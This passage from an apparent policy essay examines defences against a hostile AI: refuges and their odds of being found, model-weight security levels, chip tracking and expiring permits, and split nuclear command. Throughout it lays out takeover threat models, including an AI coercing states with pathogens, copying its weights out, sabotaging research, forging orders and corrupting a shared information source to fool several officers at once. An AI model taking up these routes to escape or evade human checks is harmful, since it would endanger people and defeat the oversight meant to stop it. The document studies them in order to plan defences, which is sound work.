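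Protection also makes it easier for governments to refuse the AI's demands after a first attack. A country whose essential workers have respirators and whose buildings have clean air can refuse and expect to keep functioning. An unprotected country might give in, and could then let the AI use its factories and soldiers. Protecting only rich countries would leave poorer ones open to this coercion.

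States have often had reason to avoid biological weapons because an outbreak may spread back to their own people. That risk restrains an AI only while the AI depends on human workers, and even then the AI could threaten a particular country or group.

An AI could make the same threat with nuclear or chemical weapons, which biodefence does little to stop. It might also attack livestock or crops, which respirators for people would not protect. Simulated losses from a deliberate foot-and-mouth outbreak in the United States range from $37 billion to $228 billion, and even the highest figure is less than 1 percent of the country's annual output. The threat of such losses could be enough to extort concessions, though they would not end civilisation.

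Biodefence does not protect against an AI that gains power through persuasion, hacking or control of the economy. Some forms could also increase people's dependence on AI. If AI systems read the sequencing data, design the vaccines and direct the emergency response, a misaligned one could deliberately fail to report an outbreak or use the crisis to gain authority. Laboratories run by people would need to check the results independently. Respirators and simple air filters carry no such risk because they work without AI.

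## Refuges for survivors

Respirators and clean air may fail or arrive too late. A refuge is a place prepared for a group to live through a global catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. It saves very few of the people alive at the time, so the main reason to build one is the value of the generations that could follow.

### Bunkers and submarines

At least nine countries have bunkers meant to keep a government working through a nuclear war, but few shelters of any kind hold more than about a year's food. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) made an early case for refuges that would protect the species. He argued that if everybody is about equally vulnerable to a disaster, it will leave either plenty of people or none, so a refuge is pointless. But if vulnerability varies a lot, the number of survivors may fall close to the minimum needed for recovery,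 and a small refuge could save enough extra people to reach it.

Hanson illustrates this with a model that extrapolates from the pattern of deaths in past wars. In it, the chance that a disaster leaves fewer than *s* survivors is proportional to *s* to the power 0.41. Halving the number of people needed for recovery therefore lowers the chance of extinction by about a quarter. Hanson thinks a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one, so a refuge should house hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers with their tools. Their descendants might regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

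People who enter a refuge only when disaster strikes may carry in an infection that has no symptoms yet. In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) therefore proposes an underground refuge that is never empty. The state would draft about 150 people at a time, much as American courts draft jurors, and most would be aged 18 to 40. They would spend a few weeks in quarantine and then about a year inside. The refuge would have an indoor farm, a small nuclear reactor and supplies for at least a few decades. Unlike Hanson, Jebari wants the inhabitants to restart industry quickly, using stored solar cells, manufacturing equipment and technical manuals.

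Jebari bases the cost on an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a similar crew and reactor and costs $2 billion, but acknowledges that the refuge might cost ten times as much. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose using the submarines themselves as refuges. If the navy replaced an Ohio's 24 missiles with 1,416 tons of supplies, each of the 155 crew members could use 5 kilograms a day for five years. However, the longest known underwater voyage lasted about three months. Five years is also about the longest a submarine could go without an overhaul in port.

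| Refuge | People | Time cut off from the surface | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebari's underground refuge | About 150 | A few decades | $2–20 billion |
| Old submarine, refitted | 100–300 | 6 months | $0.1–1 billion |
| New submarine built as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| Very large "ark" submarine | 2,000–5,000 | 10–100 years | $20–100 billion |
| Fleet of about ten submarine refuges | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |

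These costs are very rough. Ten new submarines at $2 billion each would cost $20 billion, a fifth of the price given for the fleet. Turchin and Green estimate only a 1 to 10 percent chance that submarines would ensure human survival, depending on the disaster.

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) is the main sceptical review. A refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover when nobody outside could. Beckstead finds that most disasters would either kill the people in the refuge too or leave many other survivors. Submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already serve as refuges to some extent.

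Beckstead found only two kinds of disaster that might plausibly leave a refuge's inhabitants as the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt. Even these seemed doubtful. A refuge might still be useful if it kept food, tools and skilled people together, since scattered survivors would struggle to organise themselves. But Beckstead guessed that ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security would do more good.

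### Island nations

A whole country could preserve much more than a bunker can. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked 20 island states. Each state had to be on the United Nations' list of sovereign countries, have more than 250,000 people, and have no land border or bridge to another country. They scored each one from 0 to 1 on its population, location, natural resources, politics and society.

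According to ScienceAlert, Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64. A follow-up study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), used 14 indices and accounted for the early months of COVID-19. The order stayed the same, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58. The scores depend on how much weight each factor gets and are not probabilities of survival.

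COVID-19 provides some evidence that refuges can work. A study described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) found that China and Western Australia were successful refuges during the first two years of the pandemic. China has long land borders, so a refuge doesn't have to be an island. But nobody was trying to get the virus past those borders. A deliberate attacker could release a disease inside the country before its borders closed, or in several countries at once.

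Much therefore depends on how fast a government can act. Global & Disaster Medicine reports that Boyd and Wilson advise New Zealand to rehearse imposing border controls quickly. Rehearsals are cheap compared with a new bunker and would also help in natural pandemics. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* (2022), Boyd and Wilson suggest that some southern islands might also survive a nuclear winter, which matters if an attacker combines weapons.

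### How many people recovery needs

Estimates of the smallest group that could restore the species range from under a hundred to a few thousand. Genetic studies suggest that about 70 people founded the population of Polynesia and about 70 founded that of the Americas. Hanson rounds this up to 100, assuming the survivors live close together. If survivors were scattered across the Earth and unable to reach each other, many thousands might be needed. Jebari takes 80 as the biological minimum but chooses 150 because one person can maintain roughly that many stable relationships.

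Ecologists often use a "50/500 rule", which says that a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to stay genetically varied enough to adapt in the long term. A mixed-sex submarine crew of 155 would meet the first threshold but not the second. Frozen sperm, eggs or embryos could add genetic variety, as long as the freezers kept working and somebody knew how to use the contents.

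Groups as small as the lower figures could survive if things go well, but a group of 80 could fall below the minimum after one accident or bad harvest. RAND's figure of a few thousand is a safer planning target, and reaching it would take about 20 refuges of 150 people each.

### Why isolation obstructs extermination

A pandemic spreads through most of the population without further effort by the attacker, because people infect each other. It stops at any community that cut off contact before the first infected person arrived, which is why Vermeer, in Scientific American, calls such communities the "key limitation" on extermination by disease. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, similarly argues that any catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everybody, in every kind of environment where people live, to cause extinction.

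RAND's team considered whether an AI might use drones to spray a virus on the remaining populations. But according to The Sociable, the team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died. An AI would then have to search the most remote places on Earth while losing the workers who supply its electricity and spare parts.

A refuge must be isolated before the outbreak to be an obstacle of this kind. If the disease spreads silently, the inhabitants must be inside before anyone knows about it, which is the best argument for Jebari's proposal to keep refuges permanently occupied. They also need enough food to last until they can safely leave, and the skills to feed themselves afterwards.

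Finally, the refuge must either be secret or be one of so many that the attacker cannot reach them all. Secrecy is hard to keep. In the early 1990s a journalist exposed the bunker that the US government had built for Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia. Jebari wants the refuge's location to be a state secret, but with 150 randomly drafted citizens replaced every year, 3,000 people would have lived there after 20 years. Builders and suppliers would know about it too. Having many refuges makes secrecy harder, since each one adds people who could reveal something.

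### An attacker that searches or waits

Most designers of refuges planned for disasters that end, as when fallout decays or ash settles, but a hostile AI could search for survivors or wait for them to run out of food. Beckstead writes that forces such as runaway AI "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors", and Turchin and Green agree about a malicious superintelligence. Hanson's model is not reassuring here, because it is based on wars in which nobody was hunting down the last few people on Earth.

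One way to protect survivors from an AI that searches for them is to disperse them among many refuges. Suppose the AI finds each of *n* refuges with probability *q* and destroys every one it finds, and that finding one does not help it find another. The probability that it destroys them all is then *qⁿ*. With 20 refuges and a *q* of 0.5, that is about one in a million. Even with a *q* of 0.9, it is only about 12 percent.

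However, one surviving refuge may not be enough. If recovery needs 500 people of breeding age and each refuge holds 150, at least four refuges must survive. When *q* is 0.9, the chance of that is 13 percent, and the surviving groups would still have to find each other.

A shared list of locations raises the risk even more. If the AI has a 10 percent chance of obtaining one, the chance of losing all 20 refuges is 0.1 + 0.9 × *q*²⁰. When *q* is 0.5, the risk rises from one in a million to 10 percent, and adding more refuges to the same list cannot bring it below that. Invoices from a contractor that equipped every site could serve as a list, as could satellite images if all the refuges gave off heat in the same way. Twenty copies of one design, built under one government programme, would not meet Jebari's own principle that safety barriers should be as different as possible and fail independently.

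The figures also change with time. In the table below, the AI has a 5 percent chance of finding any given refuge each year, and the refuges can hold out indefinitely.

| Years of searching | Chance that a given refuge has been found | Chance that all 20 are lost, without a list | Chance that all 20 are lost, with a 10% risk of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | About 1 in 85 million | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% | 28% |
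| 100 | 99.4% | 89% | 90% |

In the first decades the list is by far the greater danger. Over a century, the AI hardly needs it.

Moving helps protect a submarine from an AI that has a list of refuges, because the submarine's recorded position is soon out of date. But the crew must eventually come ashore to grow food. Turchin and Green's more ambitious plans give each submarine an island with a dock, stores and fertile land, but an AI could watch the islands. They also suggest painting a refuge submarine yellow and having it send out a constant signal, so that nobody mistakes it for a warship. The crew could switch the signal off in a crisis, but an AI might already have learned to recognise the submarine by its other sounds.

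Searching also takes resources that the AI could use elsewhere. *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI would prefer a simple, fast plan that removes most people to a complex one that removes everybody. This is plausible while the AI has few robots and urgent uses for them. Once it has a large industry that runs without people, a slow search would take only a small share of its resources. It might consider the search worthwhile if it feared that the survivors' descendants would build a rival AI.

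An AI can wait out the people in a refuge only if it can keep itself running. If its chips begin to fail after a few years and it cannot make more, a refuge with decades of supplies will outlast it. Turchin and Green give the example of a computer virus that turns military drones, self-driving cars and household robots against people. The attack would end when the machines ran out of energy and replacements, and submarines in remote waters might survive it.

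Refuges therefore make an AI need more capabilities to exterminate humanity. Besides killing nearly everyone else, it would have to maintain itself and find the people in hiding. Against an AI that can do both, refuges mostly delay extermination. They do even less against the route to extinction that Greenblatt considers most likely, in which an AI's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable, because the AI wouldn't have to find the survivors to kill them.

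### Whether refuges hinder disempowerment

Refuges arguably do nothing against disempowerment, because they keep people alive without giving them power, and disempowerment already leaves many people in that position. An AI that governs eight billion people has little reason to care about a few hundred more sheltering in a mine. Beckstead's review leaves out totalitarian rule partly because refuges would be of limited use against it.

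The opposing view is that a free group might one day help restore human rule, in which case the loss of power would not be permanent. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, an online table of 16 possible defences, includes communities with manual tools, seed banks and no electronics. It describes them as an insurance policy that would let people rebuild civilisation over centuries. It also calls their existence a deterrent, because the AI "cannot achieve total victory" while they remain. The table estimates that AI-directed weapons able to find and kill such remote groups are 15 to 30 years away, but gives no supporting calculation.

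The claim about deterrence is weak, since an AI can rule without total victory. The hope of restoring human rule is more reasonable, but a refuge's safety may conflict with its ability to challenge the AI. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* argues that the only real threat to a sufficiently advanced AI is another AI, so it would probably spare people who were not trying to build one. If so, a community of foragers would be safe because it was harmless, but a harmless community could not overthrow the AI. A refuge stocked with computers and engineers would have a better chance, but the AI would also have more reason to attack it.

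Hanson estimates that a group restarting from hunting and gathering could need up to 20,000 years to regain today's level of technology. The AI would keep improving its own technology in the meantime, so such a group could probably restore human rule only if the AI broke down or left.

An island nation would be a more serious challenger because it would start with factories, a government and armed forces. But closing its borders to travellers would not keep out software or propaganda, and an AI that ruled the rest of the world could cut off its trade or invade. To remain independent, the country would need to control its own computers, power stations and weapons before the takeover began.

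## Security of AI models, chips and data centres

An AI is trained and run on chips in data centres, whether it aims to kill people or to rule them, so this hardware is an obvious thing to defend. Defenders can prevent anyone from copying the model, track advanced chips, and make sure that people can stop the data centres that use them.

### Protecting model weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers. Anyone who holds the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million to train, but running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should withstand.

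| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
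| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of weights while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong defences against one do not make up for weak defences against another, and an attacker can bypass all the other precautions by stealing a poorly protected spare copy. The experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

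A task force of security engineers and AI companies is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of its standard, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The standard would keep model weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only approved code.

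Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave, which should prevent theft of the model even if other protections failed. Copying a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days at 1 megabyte per second and more than six years at 10 kilobytes per second. The slower rate would still let over 1,000 words of text leave every second. Such a limit suits internal research better than a service with millions of customers. Some of RAND's experts considered it very useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

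The limit would also make it hard to train one model across several distant sites. Secure buildings and chips take years to develop, so the draft concentrates on preparations that companies cannot make at short notice. These are meant to ensure that a company could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against state hackers to work against much of this threat too, although their draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI. A developer can shut down an AI that runs only on the developer's machines, but if the AI has copied itself elsewhere, someone must find the copies first. Securing the weights does little to stop an AI that stays on the developer's machines and does harm through the work it is permitted to do, for example by sabotaging research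 or misleading staff.

### How secure the leading companies are

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic replied that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using new software flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at about SL3.

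SL3 should be enough to keep out criminals, but some incidents cast doubt even on that. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI. Another case shows why possession of the weights matters. A few contractors used Anthropic models without authorisation, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody had taken the weights, but if someone had, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

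*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies are now recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. Going much beyond SL3 would be expensive. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), says companies would have to isolate their systems, tighten their supply chains and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow their research, so a company that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. That is a good reason to require them of every company, as the former US security official Anne Neuberger recommends. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to reach that level.

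Even perfect protection of the weights would not keep a model's abilities exclusive, because other developers can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and said this had considerably shortened the companies' development times. Training methods can also spread. According to a later RAND report, they are much harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

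### Knowing where the chips are

A developer who knows the methods still needs chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI chips to uranium, which governments track because nuclear weapons require such material. Under its proposal, states would monitor chip shipments, keep inventories, enforce export controls and warn allies about suspicious orders. They would also check that owners had really scrapped their obsolete chips. New firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could help report the chip's location.

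One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a coded message sent from a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Real networks are slower than light, so the chip is probably much closer. Checks from several places can narrow the area, and would reveal a chip that had been moved to another continent.

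Inspectors can also compare a registry of chips with what they find in a data centre. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time. If only 16 out of 100,000 were missing, the same check would reveal one less than 5 percent of the time. Such inspections can therefore detect large thefts but would usually miss small ones, which is acceptable as long as a dangerous AI needs thousands of chips.

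A chip registry would make it harder for an escaped AI to find somewhere to run, particularly if a named person were responsible for every large group of chips. But it would show only where the chips are, so data centre owners would also have to know who was renting their machines and why.

### Stopping data centres and withholding permission

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, wants governments to be able to stop AI development altogether. In its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI calls the technical, legal and institutional means of doing so the "Off Switch". A "Halt" is the worldwide moratorium that would follow if governments used it. MIRI argues that even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want the Off Switch, since it would also help against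 terrorism and other threats.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty to halt the training of the largest AI models, led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

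One proposed rule would bar anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 could complete a training run of 10²² operations in about two weeks, but one of 10²⁴ would take four years. At first, inspectors would need continual access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might show whether they were training a new model or running an existing one.

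Similar mechanisms could make a chip work only while it had a valid permit. This is safer than relying on a remote shutdown command, which an AI might block, because a permit expires unless somebody renews it. With seven-day permits, an AI that seized a data centre could run for at most a week after renewals stopped. However, a fault in the permit system could also shut down legitimate services. Robots could use similar permits. Disconnecting an AI during an attack is a separate problem, because hospitals and power companies may depend on the same data centres.

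Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a rougher method, in which rival states sabotage a dangerous project. They call the resulting deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state seemed close to building an AI that could dominate other states or escape control, its rivals could secretly disrupt its training runs or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, making them more transparent and agreeing in advance on how a confrontation would escalate.

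This plan conflicts with SL5. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that sabotage deters only if security keeps out criminals and terrorists but still lets rival states see and disrupt the project. That level of security is close to SL3. A treaty with inspectors avoids much of this conflict, since the inspectors enter by agreement. Sabotage also carries a high risk of war, according to the agenda, and is of little use against an AI that has already spread to unknown machines.

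### Which outcome compute security hinders

There is a good argument that control of compute mainly protects against disempowerment. An AI that rules people needs computers for as long as it rules, so people could end its rule years later if they could still withhold permits or cut the power. A lethal epidemic would spread without computers once an AI had released the pathogen, so switching the AI off a day later would save nobody from that disease.

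Before releasing a disease, however, the AI needs compute to design it, obtain materials and deceive or direct the people who help. Denying it compute before it strikes hinders both extermination and disempowerment. The effect of a later shutdown depends on the weapon. Heating the planet with potent industrial gases would require factories to keep making them, and hunting for people in refuges would require drones and sensors. A shutdown might stop either attack before it had killed everyone.

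An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would need compute indefinitely. If people kept a shutdown system that would work even after they died, such as chip permits that lapse unless people renew them, killing everyone would also destroy the AI. This could deter an AI that cared about its own survival and could not alter the chips or build new ones, but not one that was willing to be destroyed.

A capable AI would try to hide its plans, so people might have no reason to use an off switch until it attacked. By then, switching it off would be too late to stop a disease it had released, but might still stop a coup. Weight security and limits on training don't depend on anyone noticing an attack, so they hinder extermination and disempowerment more evenly. An off switch is also weak against gradual disempowerment. If people have trusted an AI for decades and their economy depends on it, they may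 not want to stop it even if they still can.

### What a lead of a few months buys

Guarding copies of a model is useless if anyone can download it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so weight security can keep a dangerous ability out of general use only while closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. Distillation can shorten that lead, but companies may have unreleased models that are further ahead than the ones they sell.

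If closed models are three months ahead of open-weight models, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available to download three months later. After that, no single company can withdraw it. The value of the delay depends on how long defenders need to prepare. In the table, defenders start preparing when the closed model first shows the ability, and they are exposed from the day an open-weight model has it until they are ready. The last column is based on an assumed 10 percent chance of a catastrophic attack for each year of exposure.

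| Lead of closed models | Exposure if preparation takes 6 months | Exposure if preparation takes 2 years | Chance of an attack in the 2-year case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 24 months | 19% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 21 months | 17% |
| 6 months | None | 18 months | 15% |
| 12 months | None | 12 months | 10% |

A three-month lead is slightly shorter than CEPI's 100-day target for a vaccine. Six months is enough for a company to move to SL5 if it has already made all the slow preparations. Twelve months is a little longer than the first COVID-19 vaccine took. None of these leads helps much with the hardest of RAND's biosecurity measures, which need more than four years. Three months would shorten a four-year exposure by only about a sixteenth, so work on slow defences has to start before the dangerous ability appears. The lead is also wasted if the developer fails to recognise the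 danger or keeps it secret.

A pause by one country would also gain only limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. If Chinese companies are now closer behind than the six-month estimate assumes, an American pause would gain even less time. But rivals that learn from American models would lose that help if the models stopped improving, so they might take longer to catch up and overtake them.

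More efficient training weakens hardware controls as well. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100s that would need four years to train such a model today could then do it in 18 days. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and allows governments to change the limits. Research is much harder to monitor than large data centres, because a few people can do some of it with little equipment. Scher and colleagues accept that progress in AI could make their plan less effective.

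Chip controls would delay dangerous AI, but nobody can predict with confidence for how long. They would work best if governments adopted them while training still needed large, visible facilities. They would not remove models that people had already downloaded, although rules on large groups of chips could limit how many copies ran at once.

### The danger of concentrated control

Control over compute could become a tool of oppression. If a government were the only issuer of chip permits, it could refuse them to political opponents, competing companies or other countries while using AI freely itself, and it might never give up that power. A misaligned AI that took control of the permit office could do the same, and could keep its own permits valid. SL5 creates a milder version of this problem, because fewer people can notice abuse if only a few vetted people can see what a company's most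 capable model is doing.

Supporters of a halt accept part of this objection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but believe the risk is smaller than on the present course. MIRI's earlier agenda does not quite support them, because it rates the danger of a lasting bad regime as medium both for a halt and for light regulation of private companies, which it considers similar to today's situation. It rates the danger as high only for a race by the US government to dominate AI. These are the judgements of people who favour a halt, and critics might well rate the danger of a halt higher.

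One reply is that power can also become concentrated if compute is left uncontrolled. A few companies already control the most capable models, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Another reply is that an inspector who can forbid a huge training run does not gain the use of a powerful AI. But once hospitals, banks and armies depend on AI, a threat to withhold compute could be enough to coerce a country, so a treaty would need to protect ordinary uses as well as ban dangerous ones.

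The draft treaty also lets the United States and China verify each other's compliance independently, so neither has to trust the other. This makes secret cheating harder but does not stop the two from acting together against other countries. They would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which Scher and colleagues keep small so that it can act quickly. Smaller countries would have reason to object to this arrangement.

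Permits could instead come from three separate institutions, with any two together able to renew them. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of capturing each institution, and these chances are independent, it has only a 2.8 percent chance of capturing at least two. It would need to capture two either to keep its own chips running or to shut down everybody else's. But the chances would not be independent if all three institutions relied on the same AI for advice.

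## Spreading command over weapons and government among many people

Splitting chip permits among three institutions is one example of a broader defence, spreading authority so that an attacker cannot gain it by capturing, deceiving or killing one person. Governments have done this with nuclear weapons since the 1950s to guard against mutineers, accidents and surprise attacks, and some of the same arrangements would obstruct a misaligned AI.

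### Ways of spreading command

Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out a dangerous act alone. In an American Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another centre must also send the launch command, so a launch takes four people.

Separate chains of command put forces under different leaders, so that anyone who takes control of one chain still faces the others. Saudi Arabia keeps a National Guard apart from its regular army, partly to protect against a coup.

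A government can also delegate authority in advance. Since 1952, Danish forces have had a standing order to fight back immediately if attacked, without waiting for instructions. Sweden tells its citizens in peacetime that any announcement to stop resisting is false. The Swedish warning is a useful precaution against an AI that can imitate a prime minister's voice, because people already know to ignore the forged message.

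Succession lists and alternate seats of government replace leaders who have died or lost contact. The American list has 18 officials, and one of them stays away when the rest gather in one place. Bunkers at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania and Mount Weather in Virginia, along with specially equipped aircraft, give the survivors somewhere to work. But these arrangements do little if the president is alive but has been deceived. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but they would first have to notice the deception. A list can also cause confusion. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters "I am in control here", although three people were ahead of him in the line of succession.

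States and regions can keep their own governments, police and funds, but this protects them only if the national government cannot easily override them. For example, American governors command their states' National Guard units, but the president can take control of those units.

### Nuclear command

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, judge that AI combined with nuclear weapons is much more likely than autonomous weapons to cause a global catastrophe. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions.

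Only the president can order a US nuclear launch, and no other official has to agree. Under the two-person rule, no officer can carry out the order alone, but the crews check only whether it is genuine, not whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. The two-person rule therefore protects against a rogue officer, but not against an AI that has deceived the president or can forge a valid order.

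Governments want nuclear weapons that always work when a legitimate order comes and never go off otherwise, but these aims conflict. A coded lock stops a crew from firing without permission, but it also stops the crew from firing after an attack has killed everyone who knows the code. The United States began fitting such locks in the early 1960s. British missile submarines can fire without a code from London, and each prime minister writes sealed letters telling their commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington.

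Authority granted in advance usually takes effect only under a condition, such as losing all contact with the government, and an AI might be able to fake that condition. If it blocked a submarine's communications and silenced the national broadcasters, the submarine's commander might conclude that the government no longer existed.

The need for a third officer's consent may have prevented a nuclear attack on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, the captain and political officer on other submarines could decide together to fire, but B-59's captain also needed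 the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard. Arkhipov refused. Survivors disagreed about how close the captain came to firing.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a warning in 1983, not an order to launch. A satellite system reported one American missile and then several more. The World Economic Forum (2018) recounts that the Soviets had rushed the system into service only months earlier, and that its screen read "high reliability". Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have begun with far more than the five missiles on his screen. He could judge the warning because he knew something about nuclear strategy independently of the satellites.

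### The arithmetic of persuading several people

If an AI has probability *p* of persuading or deceiving each of *n* people, and success with one does not affect its chances with the others, it succeeds with all of them with probability *pⁿ*. For example, if *p* is 0.3 and the AI needs the four officers who make up two missile crews, its chance is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent.

Stopping a more persuasive AI would take a much longer chain of people. Keeping its chance of persuading them all below 1 percent takes ten people if *p* is 0.6, and 44 if *p* is 0.9. Nobody knows what *p* would be for an AI far better at persuasion than any human. In informal games that began in 2002, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He won some and lost others. The gatekeepers were volunteers with no colleagues to consult, so the games are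 poor evidence about trained officers, but they suggest that one person alone is a weak barrier.

The AI could also try repeatedly. If it approached a different group of four every week, it would have a 34 percent chance of winning over at least one group within a year. Reporting makes this much harder. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time and gives up on a group at the first refusal. If the person who refuses raises the alarm half the time, and an alarm ends the campaign, the AI's chance of ever succeeding is only 1.6 percent. Organisations should make it easy to report strange requests, and should not punish people for refusing an order they reasonably suspect is forged.

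The assumption of independence is the least realistic part of this calculation, because people in a chain of command often rely on the same information. Suppose the AI deceives everyone 20 percent of the time by corrupting a source they all trust, and otherwise wins over each person independently with probability 0.125. Any one person still has a 30 percent chance of giving in, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but adding people now achieves very little, because the chance that they all give in can't fall below 20 percent.

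| People who must all agree | AI's chance if they are independent | AI's chance with a shared source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20% |

Nuclear decisions are exposed to this problem. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the end of a process involving many interdependent systems. If a country plans to launch before incoming missiles land, its leaders may have only minutes to decide and little time to check one source against another.

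A fifth officer looking at the same screen therefore adds less protection than a second, separate source of information. The United States tries to confirm a missile warning with both satellites and ground radar, which work on different physical principles. Having two sources would help less if a single AI system combined them and gave everyone its summary. Officers also need a way to reach people they know without using the network that delivered the order.

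### Alice, Bob and AIvan

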